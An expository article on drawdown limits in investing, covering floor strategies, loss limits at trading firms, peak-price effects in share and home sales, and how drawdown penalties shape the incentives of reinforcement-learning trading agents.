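Grossman and Zhou's rule is best for an investor with a very long horizon or, as Kardaras and colleagues show, for one who stops when the account reaches a new high. Over other horizons it may not be best. In their example, an investor's horizon ends the first time the Kelly fund falls 20% below its peak. If her floor is 80% of her account's peak, her best plan is to put everything into the Kelly fund from the beginning, five times as much as under the long-run rule. If she continued investing after that moment, she would have to hold only cash for ever.

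In *Portfolio Benchmarking under Drawdown Constraint and Stochastic Sharpe Ratio* (Agarwal and Sircar, 2016), the investor also has a floor, but her goal is to make the ratio of her wealth to its peak as high as possible on a fixed final date. She sells the risky asset as her wealth approaches its peak and buys more as her wealth falls toward the floor, stopping only if it reaches the floor.

An investor who wants a small final drawdown tries to keep the ratio of her wealth to its peak high. At the peak this ratio is already 1, its maximum, so risk can only hurt her. After a fall, she takes risk to raise the ratio. When volatility varies at random, she holds the risky asset for longer on the way up but still sells near the top. An investor who seeks growth, by contrast, still wants a higher peak when she is at one. Two accounts with the same floor can therefore respond to the same drawdown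 in opposite ways if their holders have these different goals.

### Gaps, slow recoveries and forced sales

In the model, the investor can always trade before her account falls to the floor, but a real market may open far below the previous day's close. If she holds m times her surplus in the risky asset, a sudden fall of more than 1/m breaks the floor. For the asset in the examples, m is 1.25, so only an overnight fall of more than 80% would break it. Strategies with small, steady returns require much more borrowing. With the extra return of 1.22% and volatility of 4.26% that Lan and colleagues fitted to hedge funds, the Kelly exposure is 6.7, and a sudden fall of 15% breaks the floor. Cherny and Obłój's proof covers such falls only if the value of the account from which the investor builds hers stays positive.

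Klass and Nowicki (2005) showed in *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal* that the rule can also lose its long-run growth property, and so no longer be the best one, when the investor trades only at separate dates. Some investors cannot move into cash because of lock-ups or a mandate to stay invested. *Dynamic Allocation Strategies Absolute and Relative Loss Control*, from the research institute EDHEC, adapts the rule for them by adding a hedge and leaving the portfolio unchanged.

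Recovery is slow even when everything works. After a 10% drawdown, the Kelly fund has to double to bring the account back to its peak, which takes 22 years on average in the example. After a 19% drawdown, it has to grow twentyfold, which takes 96 years on average. A full-Kelly account without a floor would need about 7 years to recover from the same 19% drawdown.

If a drawdown limit uses a peak fixed in dollars and cash earns 5%, an account that is 19% down returns to its peak in a little over four years without taking any risk. Some versions of the rule let the recorded peak decline over time, so an old loss gradually stops counting. An investor who lives on withdrawals, however, can't guarantee any floor, because once she holds only cash, the next withdrawal takes the account below it.

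Holders of similar positions may also have to sell at the same time. Below the peak, an investor who keeps m times her surplus in the asset must sell about (m − 1)% of her position for each 1% fall in the price. That is 0.25% if m is 1.25 and 5.7% if m is 6.7. In the second case, if those sales push the price down another 0.5%, she has to sell a further 2.9%. The danger therefore comes from combining a floor with heavy borrowing and similar holdings, rather than from the floor alone. The fund sales of August 2007, which Drechsler's model may help explain, were much like this.

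### Limits on other people's money

Multi-manager hedge funds divide their capital among many trading teams, and such a firm may set each team a loss limit in steps. Suppose a team with 100 has its capital halved after a 5% drawdown and loses its job at 7.5%. The team always invests all the capital it has:

| Drawdown from the peak | Capital at work | Loss still allowed | Price fall that ends the job |
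|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.5 | 7.5% |
| 4.9% | about 100 | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 7% | 50 | 0.5 | 1% |

Grossman and Zhou's investor would keep the last column constant by shrinking her position as the surplus shrank. Under the stepped limit, a team that waits for the firm to act takes more and more risk relative to the loss it is still allowed, except for a brief drop after the cut. A team that wants to keep its job has to cut its own positions well before the 5% line, so the limit can reduce risk even before the firm acts.

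Whether the team wants to do this depends on who bears the losses if it fails. The investor with a floor on her own savings bears every loss above it. A dismissed trader loses his job and future bonuses, but the firm bears the trading loss. A trader who could soon start at another firm with a new peak has little reason to cut risk, like Drechsler's manager with a good outside option.

Retail proprietary-trading firms, which charge members of the public to trade on the firm's account for a share of the profits, can revive this motive in its strongest form. Suppose a trader pays 150 for an account of 50,000 that the firm closes if it falls 2,500 below its running peak. After losing 2,000, he has 500 left to lose. For another 150, he could have a new account with 2,500 to lose and no deficit to make up. Closure hurts him only if the damaged account is worth more to him than a new one minus its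 price, which is unlikely. The limit is meant to restrain him, but because the firm bears any loss beyond it, he might as well risk the remaining 500 on one large trade.

Counting unrealised profit in the peak can add to this. A position that gains 2,000 and then loses it all leaves the account at its starting balance of 50,000 but raises the floor from 47,500 to 49,500, so the trader can now lose only 500. This encourages traders to take profits early rather than hold a position through a swing. If the floor stops rising once it reaches the starting balance, it becomes fixed and no longer reduces the trader's long-run growth.

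All of this follows from the terms of the accounts. The firms' trading records would show how often traders act on the incentive, and the firms' loss limits may differ a good deal from the ones assumed here.

### Limiting the average of the worst drawdowns

A floor concerns only the worst moment in an account's history. Chekhlov, Uryasev and Zabarankin proposed a softer measure, conditional drawdown-at-risk, which is the average of the worst drawdowns over a period. To calculate it at the 80% level, one takes the drawdown on every date and averages the largest 20% of them.

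Suppose an account's ten month-end values are 100, 110, 120, 130, 117, 104, 110.5, 123.5, 130 and 136.5. Four of them are below the running peak, by 10%, 20%, 15% and 5%. The two worst drawdowns average 17.5%, which is the conditional drawdown-at-risk at the 80% level. At the 0% level, the measure is the average drawdown over all ten months, here 5%. As the level approaches 100%, it becomes the maximum drawdown, here 20%. By choosing the level, an investor can decide how much weight to give the one worst month, which may have been bad luck, relative to long stretches below the peak.

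The measure also makes the calculation manageable. Cherny and Obłój describe the problem as finding the portfolio with the highest expected return whose drawdowns stay within a limit. Chekhlov and his co-authors reduce this to a linear programme, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of variables. This is possible if profits add up instead of compounding. The account's value on each date is then a weighted sum of the assets' past profits, and the running peak is the smallest number that is at least as large as every value so far. Each drawdown is the running peak minus the current value, and averaging the worst drawdowns needs only one more variable for each date.

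Unlike a floor, a limit of this kind applies only when the investor chooses her portfolio, which she does once. She picks a portfolio whose drawdowns in past or simulated data stayed within the limit. The method doesn't require her to sell after a loss, so if the future is worse than the data, her drawdown will exceed the limit while she still holds the same portfolio.

### Dismissing a manager after a drawdown

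Investors can also use a drawdown as evidence about a manager's skill. Kardaras and colleagues note that the US futures regulator requires advisers to disclose their "worst peak-to-valley drawdown", and that several common performance ratios divide a fund's return by some measure of its drawdowns. Chakraborty and Ray's data show that funds just below their high-water marks close more often, but the closures don't establish whether investors got rid of the less skilled managers.

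How well a drawdown separates good managers from bad ones depends on the size of the limit. Suppose managers run their funds at a constant volatility of 10% a year. Skill shows in the Sharpe ratio, the extra return per unit of volatility. On average, the first drawdown of a given size arrives after this many years:

| Sharpe ratio | First 10% drawdown | First 20% drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no skill) | 1.1 | 4.6 |
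| 0.5 | 1.6 | 11 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 35 |

An investor who dismisses managers at a 10% drawdown will keep an excellent one for two and a half years on average, only about a year longer than a useless one. A 20% limit works much better, but the useless manager stays for almost five years, collecting a management fee.

The right limit also depends on volatility. If the excellent manager runs the fund at 20% volatility instead of 10%, with twice the return, his first 20% drawdown comes after 2.7 years on average instead of 35. An investor who applies the same limit to all her managers will therefore dismiss mostly volatile ones.

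These waits assume that managers ignore the limit. A manager with no skill who follows Grossman and Zhou's rule will avoid the termination point by holding more and more cash. A skilled manager who follows it will look mediocre, because he has little money invested after every loss. Drawdown no longer distinguishes between them, so an investor has to look at how much risk each took to earn his return.

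## Investors who measure their losses from the highest price

Most people who own shares or a home face no drawdown limit and earn no fee for passing an old high, so a past peak can affect them only if they remember and care about it.

Researchers look at decisions to sell for signs that investors measure losses from the highest price. Owners sell more readily at a gain than at a loss, which economists call the disposition effect. Most studies measure the gain or loss from the purchase price. In a study of share and home sales published in February 2026, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues also measured it from the highest price since the purchase.

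### Selling when a price passes its old high

The share data come from Barclays Stockbroking, a British online broker, and cover about 8,800 accounts and 58,863 sales between April 2012 and March 2016. Most account holders are small investors. The median portfolio is worth about £10,000 and holds shares in three companies.

For homes, they drew a random sample of about 3.6 million purchases from the official register of sales in England and Wales from 1995 to 2019. A home has a market price only when someone buys it, so they used a local price index to estimate its value in each quarter after the purchase. The last estimate before a sale has a correlation of 0.9 with the sale price.

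This study counts a high as a peak only if it remains the highest price since the purchase for at least a week for a share, or at least nine months for a home. Suppose an investor buys a share at 100, and it rises to 130, falls to 104 and months later reaches 135. The past peak is still 130, and 135 replaces it only if the price doesn't exceed 135 for a week. The current price can therefore be above the past peak for a while, whereas it can never be above the running peak.

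The average share in the sample was 16% below its peak and 5% below its purchase price. To be sure that investors were paying attention, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues looked mainly at days on which an investor sold at least one holding. Their estimates imply these chances of a sale:

| Current price | Share, on a day when its owner sells something | Home, in one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Below the purchase price | 11.4% | 0.75% |
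| Above the purchase price, below the peak | 17.1% | 0.85% |
| Above both | 26.1% | 1.16% |

Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues report that owners are 130% more likely to sell a share, and 96% more likely to sell a home, when its price is above both the purchase price and the previous peak than when it is below the purchase price. The figure for homes adjusts for the type of property and the years since purchase, and without those adjustments it is 55%. For an asset already above its purchase price, passing the peak raises the chance of a sale by about half for a share and about a third for a home.

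The nine-percentage-point increase for shares is an average over all prices above the peak. When the estimate also accounts for the size of each gain or loss, the chance of a sale jumps by about 4 points at the peak and rises by another 1.8 points for each 1% above it. The jump also appears among shares with similar gains since purchase, so large gains alone don't explain it. For shares within about 2% of the purchase price, the estimate is too uncertain to tell.

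With homes, the effect could be confused with that of a rising market, when more homes sell anyway. The estimated values come from local indices, so all the homes of one type in a district tend to pass their old highs at about the same time. The effect remained when the researchers allowed for differences between quarters and between properties.

Share owners were most eager to sell at a new high when the share had beaten a falling market. In the 2023 working paper by Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues, the step at the peak is largest, at 11 points, when the FTSE 100 index of large British companies has fallen since both the purchase and the peak. It is about 7 points when the index has risen since both.

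### The higher of two prices

The peak is never below the purchase price, so no asset can be above its peak and below its purchase price. The data therefore can't show whether owners dislike selling below each price separately or compare the current price only with the higher one. In *Investor Logins and the Disposition Effect*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2025) used the purchase price and the price on the day the investor last logged in to her account, either of which can be the higher.

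In their model, an investor who has seen two prices measures from the higher one. Suppose she buys at 100, logs in when the share is at 110 and logs in again when it is at 105. If she measures from 110, she has lost 5 and is reluctant to sell, although she has gained 5 since the purchase. An investor who never looked at 110 would see only a gain. The estimates for days on which an investor sold something are:

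| | Below the price at the last login | Above the price at the last login |
|---|---|---|
| Below the purchase price | 15.2% | 12.6% |
| Above the purchase price | 20.3% | 30.1% |

A gain since the last login slightly lowers the chance of a sale for a share below its purchase price, but raises it by almost ten points for a share above it. If the two prices had separate effects, the gain would raise the chance by the same amount in both rows. The difference between the rows is roughly what the model predicts, because only a share above both prices is above the higher one.

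A share above its purchase price but below its last-login price is a third more likely to be sold than one below both, so some investors must give weight to the purchase price. The difference is only about a tenth across all days when investors logged in, including days when they sold nothing.

Investors choose when to log in, and many log in more often when the market is up. If the investors who prefer good news also like to sell winners, they could produce this pattern without remembering any price. To correct for the choice of when to log in, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues matched investors to their nearest weather station. Investors logged in more on days with poor visibility, and the weather probably has no other effect on whether a small investor sells. The pattern was much the same after the correction.

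The peak stands out among old prices, but the previous day's price matters nearly as much. In the later study, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues compared the peak with the price a day, a week, a month and a quarter earlier, and at the start of the year. In the version with the most controls, passing the peak adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of a sale, passing the purchase price adds 5.1, and passing the previous day's price adds 2.4. The effect of the price a month earlier is below one point, and that of the price a quarter earlier is close to zero.

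Investors respond more strongly when a share's price passes an older peak. Passing a peak from the current month raises the chance of a sale by about 40%, and passing one at least five months old raises it by about 55%. With homes, recent peaks have the stronger effect, perhaps because owners who aren't thinking of moving have little reason to remember what their house was worth years ago.

### Laboratory prices and yearly highs

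In 2011, Baucells, Weber and Welfens found less support for the peak as a reference point in a laboratory experiment with hypothetical sequences of share prices, where the first and last prices had the most influence. One likely reason for the difference is that the participants didn't own the shares and saw each price only briefly, whereas Barclays customers could have an old high in mind for months.

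Arkes and colleagues (2010) found in experiments in China, South Korea and the United States that reference points move further after a gain than after a loss. An investor whose reference point rose to each new high and never came down would measure losses from the running peak. Most people are probably between this extreme and having a reference point that always matches the current price.

Reference prices also depend on what investors can see. Frydman and Rangel (2014) found a weaker disposition effect in the laboratory when the purchase price was less prominent. Birru (2015) found that the effect disappears after a share split, in which a company might replace each share worth 130 with two worth 65. Investors seem not to adjust the old price for the split, so they no longer know whether they have a gain. If the same is true of peaks, a split would remove an old peak's influence without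 changing anyone's wealth.

Newspapers and trading websites publish a share's highest price in the past 52 weeks. Heath, Huddart and Lang (1999) reported that employees were more likely to exercise their stock options once the share price passed its highest level of the previous year. George and Hwang (2004) found that the 52-week high acts as a reference point in momentum trading, the practice of buying shares that have recently done well. Baker, Pan and Wurgler (2012) found that past peak prices influence mergers and acquisitions.

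The Barclays data show a weaker version of the effect found among employees. Investors who held a share when it reached its high of the past year are about 3 percentage points more likely to sell once the price passes that high. That is a third of the effect of passing the peak since purchase. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues expected the smaller effect, because a yearly high is probably less memorable than the highest price since purchase.

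Yearly and all-time highs can also predict opposite returns. Li and Yu (2012) found that the American stock market tends to do well after it has been near its 52-week high and badly after it has been near its historical high. These market-level results don't measure how much risk individuals took. An employee who exercises options at a new high and sells the shares has reduced his risk, while a trader who buys shares near their highs may have increased his.

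### Taxes, beliefs and regret

Tax probably doesn't explain why people hold on to homes and shares that are below their peak price, because the peak doesn't affect the tax bill. British owners pay no tax on a gain from their main home, and second homes are only about 3% of the housing stock. Investors in shares have a tax reason to sell at a loss, because they can set the loss against other gains. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues give the example of two holdings worth £1,000 each, one up 13% since purchase and the other down 18%. An investor who pays 18% tax and has other gains to offset would save about £61 by selling the loser instead of the winner.

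Passing the peak adds 0.36 points to the quarterly chance of a sale where and when mortgages are small relative to home values, and 0.20 points where they are large. The effect should be strongest where people have borrowed most if it arose because some home owners can't sell after prices fall, when they owe more than the home would fetch.

Two explanations remain. An owner may believe that the peak was the asset's true value and expect the price to return to it. Or she may regret not having sold at the top and avoid selling now because that would make the missed chance final. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues tested regret by asking whether investors react to peaks from before they bought a share, since an investor can't regret failing to sell a share she didn't yet own.

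For this test, they took each share's highest price in the past year and divided investors by whether they held the share on the day it reached that price. Passing the old high raised the chance of a sale by 3.0 percentage points among those who did, with a margin of error from 2.0 to 4.0. For those who bought later, the effect was −0.15 points, with a margin from −1.7 to 1.4. The later buyers did respond to their own purchase price, since a gain on it raised their chance of selling by 15 points.

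To test whether investors expected a recovery, the researchers looked at top-ups, purchases of more of a share the investor already owns. Investors were more likely to top up a share the further it had fallen below its peak, as they would be if they expected it to recover. The effect was about the same size whether the peak came before or after the investor first bought the share.

Investors who bought after a high therefore behaved as if the price would return to it when deciding whether to buy more, but ignored the high when deciding whether to sell. A belief in recovery can't easily explain both. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues suggest that people may believe more strongly in peaks they have lived through, but if so, peaks from before the purchase should also have had less effect on top-ups. Belief probably explains most of the top-ups, and regret probably explains at least part of the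 reluctance to sell.

On average, the belief was wrong over the following year. Shares that investors kept while they were below their peaks lagged the FTSE 100 by 1.3%, while those they sold above their peaks beat it by 2.0%. Someone with two £1,000 holdings, one above its peak and one below, would have been about £33 better off after a year by selling the one below rather than the one above. These figures come from a single four-year period in which British share prices changed little overall.

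Homes show the same pattern. Homes sold above their peaks gained 12.5% over the next two years, while homes kept below their peaks gained 6.5%. The cost to a homeowner is harder to judge, because someone who sells one home often buys another in the same market and shares in its later gains.

### Keeping a fallen share and buying more

In their login study, Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues treat holding a share as a gamble, because its price may rise or fall, while the money from a sale goes into something safe. At Barclays, the proceeds go automatically into an account that pays interest. An investor who refuses to sell below the peak therefore keeps a risk she could have ended, but she hasn't necessarily taken on more risk than she had before the price fell.

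The main estimates cover days on which the investor sold something, so they mostly show which holding she chose to sell, not whether she kept more risk overall. If she owns two shares worth £1,000 each and sells the one above its peak, she has £1,000 left in shares, the same as if she had sold the other. Her total risk differs only if one share is more volatile than the other.

Days on which investors logged in are more informative, because they include days when an investor sold nothing. In the login study, the chance of selling a given share on such a day was 0.96% if its price was below both the purchase price and the last-login price, and 1.86% if it was above both. At these rates, an investor would sell after an average of about 104 logins in the first case and 54 in the second. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found the same kind of effect for peak prices on login days. Investors thus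 seem to keep their risk for longer when a share's price is below a reference price.

The top-ups are direct evidence of added risk. For shares below their high of the past year, the working paper by Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues gives estimates that imply roughly these chances of a top-up on a login day:

| | Just below the high | 20% below the high |
|---|---|---|
| Investor held the share at its high | 0.3% | 0.5% |
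| Investor bought the share later | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The change per 1% of loss is so small that the published figure has only one significant digit, so the second column could be off by 0.1 points either way. Even so, top-ups are rare at any distance from the peak, with perhaps two more per thousand logins after a 20% fall.

Investors top up more as a share falls further below its peak, but less as it falls further below what they paid. Those just below their purchase price top up on about 0.9% of login days, and those 20% below it on about 0.7%. The value function does not explain this difference if investors measure their losses from the peak. When a share trades at 104, an investor who bought at 100 and saw a peak of 130 and another who bought at 130 are both 26 below the peak, so the value function makes them equally willing to gamble. But the first may still think she chose well, while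 the second may have begun to doubt her choice.

An investor who tops up can also end up with no more risk than she had before the fall. Suppose she has 130 in shares and 130 in cash, so half her money is at risk. If the shares fall to 104, they make up 44% of the remaining 234. She has to buy 13 more to get back to half, and only a larger purchase would put more than half her money at risk. The fund manager with borrowed money had to sell instead. The estimates cover whether investors topped up but not how much they bought, and an investor may have money outside her Barclays account.

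The value function also doesn't fit the pattern of sales. The holder in the coin-flip example refused stakes that were too large for the distance to the peak. By the same rule, if a share with a peak of 130 is likely to move 10% up or down, its owner should want to keep it at prices below about 122 and sell it between 122 and 130. The further the price falls below 122, the less she should want to sell.

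Investors became sharply more likely to sell a share once its price passed the peak. Among shares below their peaks with the same gain since purchase, they were slightly more likely to sell those that had fallen further, by about 0.8 percentage points for each extra 10% fall. This looks more like a simple rule of not selling below the old high than a taste for risk that grows as the price falls. The rule could come from regret, which depends on whether the price is below the peak and perhaps little on how far below it is.

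It is also unclear whether the peak makes owners hold on below it or sell above it, since the comparison shows only a difference between the two. Some evidence from chess suggests that people become more cautious when they reach a record. Anderson and Green (2018) found that players stop playing once they pass their previous highest rating. Stopping protects the new record, and the investor in Agarwal and Sircar's model similarly sells as her wealth approaches its peak.

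In experiments, Walasek and Stewart (2015) offered people a series of bets that could end in a gain or a loss, and varied the largest gain on offer. People who had seen larger possible gains were less likely to accept a given bet, apparently because its gain seemed small by comparison. The peak here was the largest gain in earlier bets, not the participants' own past wealth, so the result doesn't show how someone acts after losing money.

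The disposition effect also seems to be limited to certain assets and people. It tends to be weaker among professional investors and more experienced ones. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found no clear sign of it in mutual funds, whether they measured from the purchase price or the last-login price. This was true even of investors who held both funds and shares on the same day and showed the effect in their shares. Earlier researchers found that investors may even prefer to sell funds that have lost money. A private investor who waits for her share to return to 130 may therefore withdraw from a fund after a similar fall.

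## Drawdown terms in the rewards of trained trading agents

The designer of a trained trading agent has to specify in the reward formula how much an old peak influences the agent, whereas a human investor may not know how much one influences her. Small changes to the formula can reverse what the agent does after a loss.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. A trading agent usually trains in a simulator on years of past prices. Each day it receives a list of numbers about the market and its account, called the state, and chooses a position. The simulator then gives it a reward, such as the day's percentage gain. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for turning states into positions, to make choices followed by a higher total reward more likely. One pass through the data is called an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, for example 1% less for each day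 of delay. Moody and Saffell were already training trading agents this way in 2001, with rewards based on the Sharpe ratio.

If the reward depends on a drawdown, the state has to include the peak. Suppose two accounts are each worth 104 and hold the same shares, but one is at its peak and the other has fallen from 130. An agent that observes only cash, holdings and prices can't tell them apart, so it has to make the same trade in both, even though the rewards differ. *PPO-HRAP* (Duong and Huynh, 2026) makes this point and includes the current drawdown among the 13 numbers its agent observes.

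The agent still needs the running peak after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) deals with the general problem of policies that depend on rewards collected so far. A trading program can easily track the peak, but someone has to choose its starting value when the agent takes over an existing account. If the peak starts at the account's current value of 104, the agent will behave as if the account had never lost anything.

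Working out which policy earns the most reward shows what a formula encourages, though a trained agent may not find that policy.

### A charge for every day below the peak

Yerra and Allam (2026), in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, trained an agent to trade 30 large American technology and growth shares. Its daily reward was

0.0001 · (change in the account ÷ starting value) − 0.1 · D²,

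where D is the drawdown as a fraction of the running peak. They expected the squared term to put more and more pressure on the agent to cut its exposure as the drawdown deepened.

The penalty does grow with the drawdown, but so does the benefit of getting out of it. If the asset gains on average, the agent gets out sooner by holding more of it. Suppose the agent cares only about the penalty, cash earns nothing, and it can trade at any moment. Its total future charge then has the form K · D², where K is a constant. Let θ be its position as a fraction of the peak. The asset's average return μ reduces the future charge at the rate 2 · K · D · θ · μ, and its volatility σ increases it at the rate K · θ² · σ². The difference is largest when

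θ = (μ/σ²) · D.

With the earlier return of 5% and volatility of 20%, θ is 1.25 · D. If the peak is 130, the agent holds nothing at 130, 16.25 in the asset at 117 and 32.5 at 104. Doubling the penalty or changing the discount rate does not change these positions. The penalty therefore makes the agent most cautious at the peak and leads it to take more risk after each loss, much like Agarwal and Sircar's investor, who wanted a small drawdown on a fixed date. Adding the return term gives the agent a reason to hold some of the asset at the peak too.

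The shape of the penalty also affects how much risk the agent takes. If an account is 20% below its peak, a fair coin flip that would change the drawdown to 10% or 30% leaves the average drawdown at 20%, so a penalty proportional to the drawdown D makes no difference to the choice. A squared penalty discourages the flip, because the average of D² rises from 0.04 to 0.05. Under the proportional penalty, the agent would hold as much as it was allowed of any asset with a positive average return until the account got close to its peak.

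If an episode ends when the account is empty, an agent far below its peak could get more reward by going bankrupt than by continuing to trade, unless the designer adds a large penalty for ruin. Yerra and Allam's penalty subtracts 0.004 a day for staying 20% below the peak, or 1.0 over 250 days, but only 0.1 once for losing everything.

Yerra and Allam trained their agent on data from 2013 to 2018 and tested it on 2019 to 2023. The agent gained 190% with a maximum drawdown of 42.5%, while holding all 30 shares in equal amounts gained 244% with a maximum drawdown of 36.7%. The agent's gain was typical, since 21 training runs with different random starting points gained 195% on average.

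It is hard to tell what effect the penalty had. In the formula as printed, one day at a 20% drawdown subtracts as much reward as a gain of 40 times the starting value adds. The best policy would then be to hold almost nothing but cash, so either the program scaled the terms differently or the training did not find that policy. The listed state also doesn't include the peak. Yerra and Allam varied the agent's news signals and compared training algorithms, but their comparisons don't isolate the penalty's effect.

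The agent beat the equal holding only from May 2020 to December 2021, when the market was recovering from the crash. It gained 145%, while the equal holding gained 111%. In 2022, as prices kept falling, the agent lost 39% and the equal holding lost 29%. Buying more after losses would produce this pattern, but so would always holding the riskier shares.

### A charge only when the drawdown grows

Duong and Huynh penalize their agent only on days when the drawdown increases, to avoid repeatedly punishing it for an old loss. Their basic penalty is 0.05 times the increase. If an account at its peak loses 1%, the agent's reward falls by 1% plus a 0.05% penalty, while a 1% gain carries no penalty. The loss therefore weighs 1.05 times as much as an equal gain, compared with 2.25 times for the median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study.

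The extra 5% penalty on losses has a large effect because daily price swings are much bigger than the average daily gain. For an asset with a yearly volatility of 20%, the average daily loss, counting days without a loss as zero, is about 0.5%. A 5% penalty on that loss is 0.025% a day, or 6.3% a year. The agent would therefore get a higher reward from holding cash than from holding an asset that earns 5% a year more.

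If the asset earned 10% more than cash, an agent rewarded only for growth would choose the Kelly exposure of 2.5. With drawdowns measured daily, the charge reduces this to about 0.9. Measuring them weekly would lower the charge to 2.9% a year and raise the exposure to about 1.8. The agent's caution therefore depends on how often the program measures drawdowns, which a designer might consider a technical detail.

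This agent takes slightly more risk when it is below its peak. When the account is 20% down, a loss of 1% of its value is only 0.8% of the peak, so the yearly penalty falls to 5.1% and the best exposure rises to about 1.2. But Duong and Huynh's version also raises the penalty when the VIX, an index of the volatility that traders expect in American shares, is above its average for the past year. At two standard deviations above average, the penalty doubles and the agent would hold none of this asset. The VIX usually rises when share prices fall, so the agent would probably cut its risk in a market fall.

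The agent was tested on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, from 2020 to 2022. PPO and SAC in the table are two common training algorithms. The level penalty is applied daily and is proportional to the drawdown.

| Agent | Return, main run | Maximum drawdown, main run | Return, average of five runs | Maximum drawdown, average of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duong and Huynh's agent | 27.6% | 18.5% | 27.3% | 18.8% |
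| PPO, profit only | 17.6% | 34.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% |
| PPO, level penalty | 5.9% | 9.5% | 5.8% | 35.5% |
| SAC, profit only | 17.6% | 34.1% | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| Buy and hold | 17.6% | 34.1% | | |

Duong and Huynh's own agent has stable results, but the drawdown penalty may not be the reason. Only 40% of each position comes from the trained policy. The other 60% comes from a fixed rule that holds the fund in a calm, rising market and bets against it in a crisis. Duong and Huynh tried several values for the rule's share, but they report no version that keeps the rule and drops the penalty, so the two effects can't be separated.

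The comparison with the other agents is less reliable. The five runs include random seed 42, which the main run also used. If SAC had repeated its 34.1% drawdown with that seed, the average of the five would be at least 6.8%, even if the other four runs had none. The reported average is 4.7%, so the same seed must have given a different result. The level penalty has the same problem, because a run with a 9.5% drawdown can't belong to a group with an average of 35.5% and a standard deviation of 3.2 points. On two other index funds, the agent with the level penalty had exactly the same return and drawdown as buy and hold.

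Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, also charges for increases in drawdown, as one of eleven parts of a reward for currency trading. The heaviest weight is on forced liquidation, which discourages escape through ruin. Saidd compared seven versions of the reward. The first has profit alone, and each later version adds to the one before until the seventh has all eleven parts:

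| Reward | Return | Maximum drawdown | Average depth of adding to losing positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 27.8% | 10.5% | 0.121 |
| Second version | 12.2% | 8.6% | 0.127 |
| Fifth version | 41.7% | 4.1% | 0.156 |
| Sixth version | 24.6% | 7.7% | 0.089 |
| All eleven parts | 57.1% | 2.3% | 0.169 |

The six later versions add ten parts in total, so at least one adds more than one part, and the table can't isolate the effect of the drawdown penalty. Saidd used one random seed, measured every result on the training data, and did not use the held-out year. He presents the differences as descriptions of the system's behaviour, not as forecasts of profit.

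The last column is the closest thing in these studies to a measure of gambling after losses. The agent with the full reward added to losing positions more than the one rewarded only for profit, even though its reward penalizes this. But a position can lose money while the account is at a new high, so the column doesn't show what the agent did when the account was below its peak.

### The free bet after a record loss

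Duong and Huynh's penalty applies again when an account recovers and falls back. If the drawdown goes from 0 to 20%, back to 10% and then to 20% again, the agent is penalized for a total of 30 percentage points. A designer who cares about the maximum drawdown could instead penalize only the largest drawdown of the episode, here 20%. The agent could then take some later risks without penalty.

Suppose an account has had a drawdown of 20%, has since recovered to 95 and has a peak of 100. The agent can bet 10% of the account on a fair coin. If it loses, the account falls to 85.5, a drawdown of 14.5%. The record is still 20%, so there is no charge. If the agent makes the same bet at 100 before it has lost anything, tails gives it a first drawdown of 10% and a charge for all 10 points:

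| Account, with a peak of 100 | Record drawdown before the bet | Drawdown if the bet loses | Average addition to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10% | 5 points |
| 95 | 5% | 14.5% | 4.75 points |
| 95 | 20% | 14.5% | 0 |
| 85 | 20% | 23.5% | 1.75 points |
| 80 | 20% | 28% | 4 points |

In the second and third rows, the account is worth 95 and is 5% below its peak, yet the same bet risks a heavy penalty in one row and none in the other. In the row with no penalty, the agent can stake up to 15 without risking one. The agent's caution depends on its worst past loss as well as its distance from the peak. It is careful at a first peak, careless in the middle of a range of losses it has already been penalized for, and careful again near the bottom of that range.

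A floor at 80% of the peak puts the limit in the same place. But Grossman and Zhou's investor reduces her bets well before she reaches the floor, whereas the penalty gives this agent no reason to reduce its bets until a single one could carry it past its record drawdown. The agent can also exceed the record if it accepts the penalty on the extra points.

Accepting a larger maximum drawdown can be worthwhile early in an episode. Suppose that raising the maximum from 10% to 15% reduces the agent's reward by 5 points but lets it hold larger positions that earn an average of 0.02 points more a day. Over 250 days, the larger positions make up the 5 points, but over the last 50 days they earn only 1. The agent should therefore take its worst loss early, if at all.

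A program may apply a drawdown penalty in instalments, each time the drawdown reaches a new record. Discounting then gives the agent a reason to delay record losses. With a discount of 1% a day, a penalty 100 days from now counts for only 37% of its size. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about a different problem, explains that instalments add up exactly to the final amount only if there is no discounting. Applying the whole penalty at the end of the episode avoids the difference.

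To use the range in which further losses add no penalty, an agent has to know its maximum drawdown so far. The trading environment in *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a study of agents that learn from records of their own earlier episodes, shows the agent this figure and a limit of 20%. An older system, by Almahdi and Yang (2017), used the expected maximum drawdown in its objective. This is an average over possible futures, so a large past loss doesn't necessarily let the agent make later bets without penalty.

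### Rewards only for new highs

An agent that is rewarded only when its account rises above its previous peak has the incentives of a manager who earns a performance fee above a high-water mark. Without discounting, its total reward is the final peak minus the starting one, so losses after its last new high do not reduce that total.

The end of the episode gives it a short horizon, so it has the same reason to gamble as the manager in the one-year coin-flip example. Suppose the account has no average gain and moves up or down each day by a typical amount s. The expected rise in the peak over n days is about 0.8 · s · √n if the account starts at its peak, so doubling the daily moves doubles the reward. Below the peak, small moves earn little:

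| Typical daily move | Days left | Expected reward, account at its peak of 130 | Expected reward, account at 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 250 | 16 | 2 |
| 2.6 | 250 | 33 | 13 |
| 2.6 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 13 | 10 | 33 | 13 |

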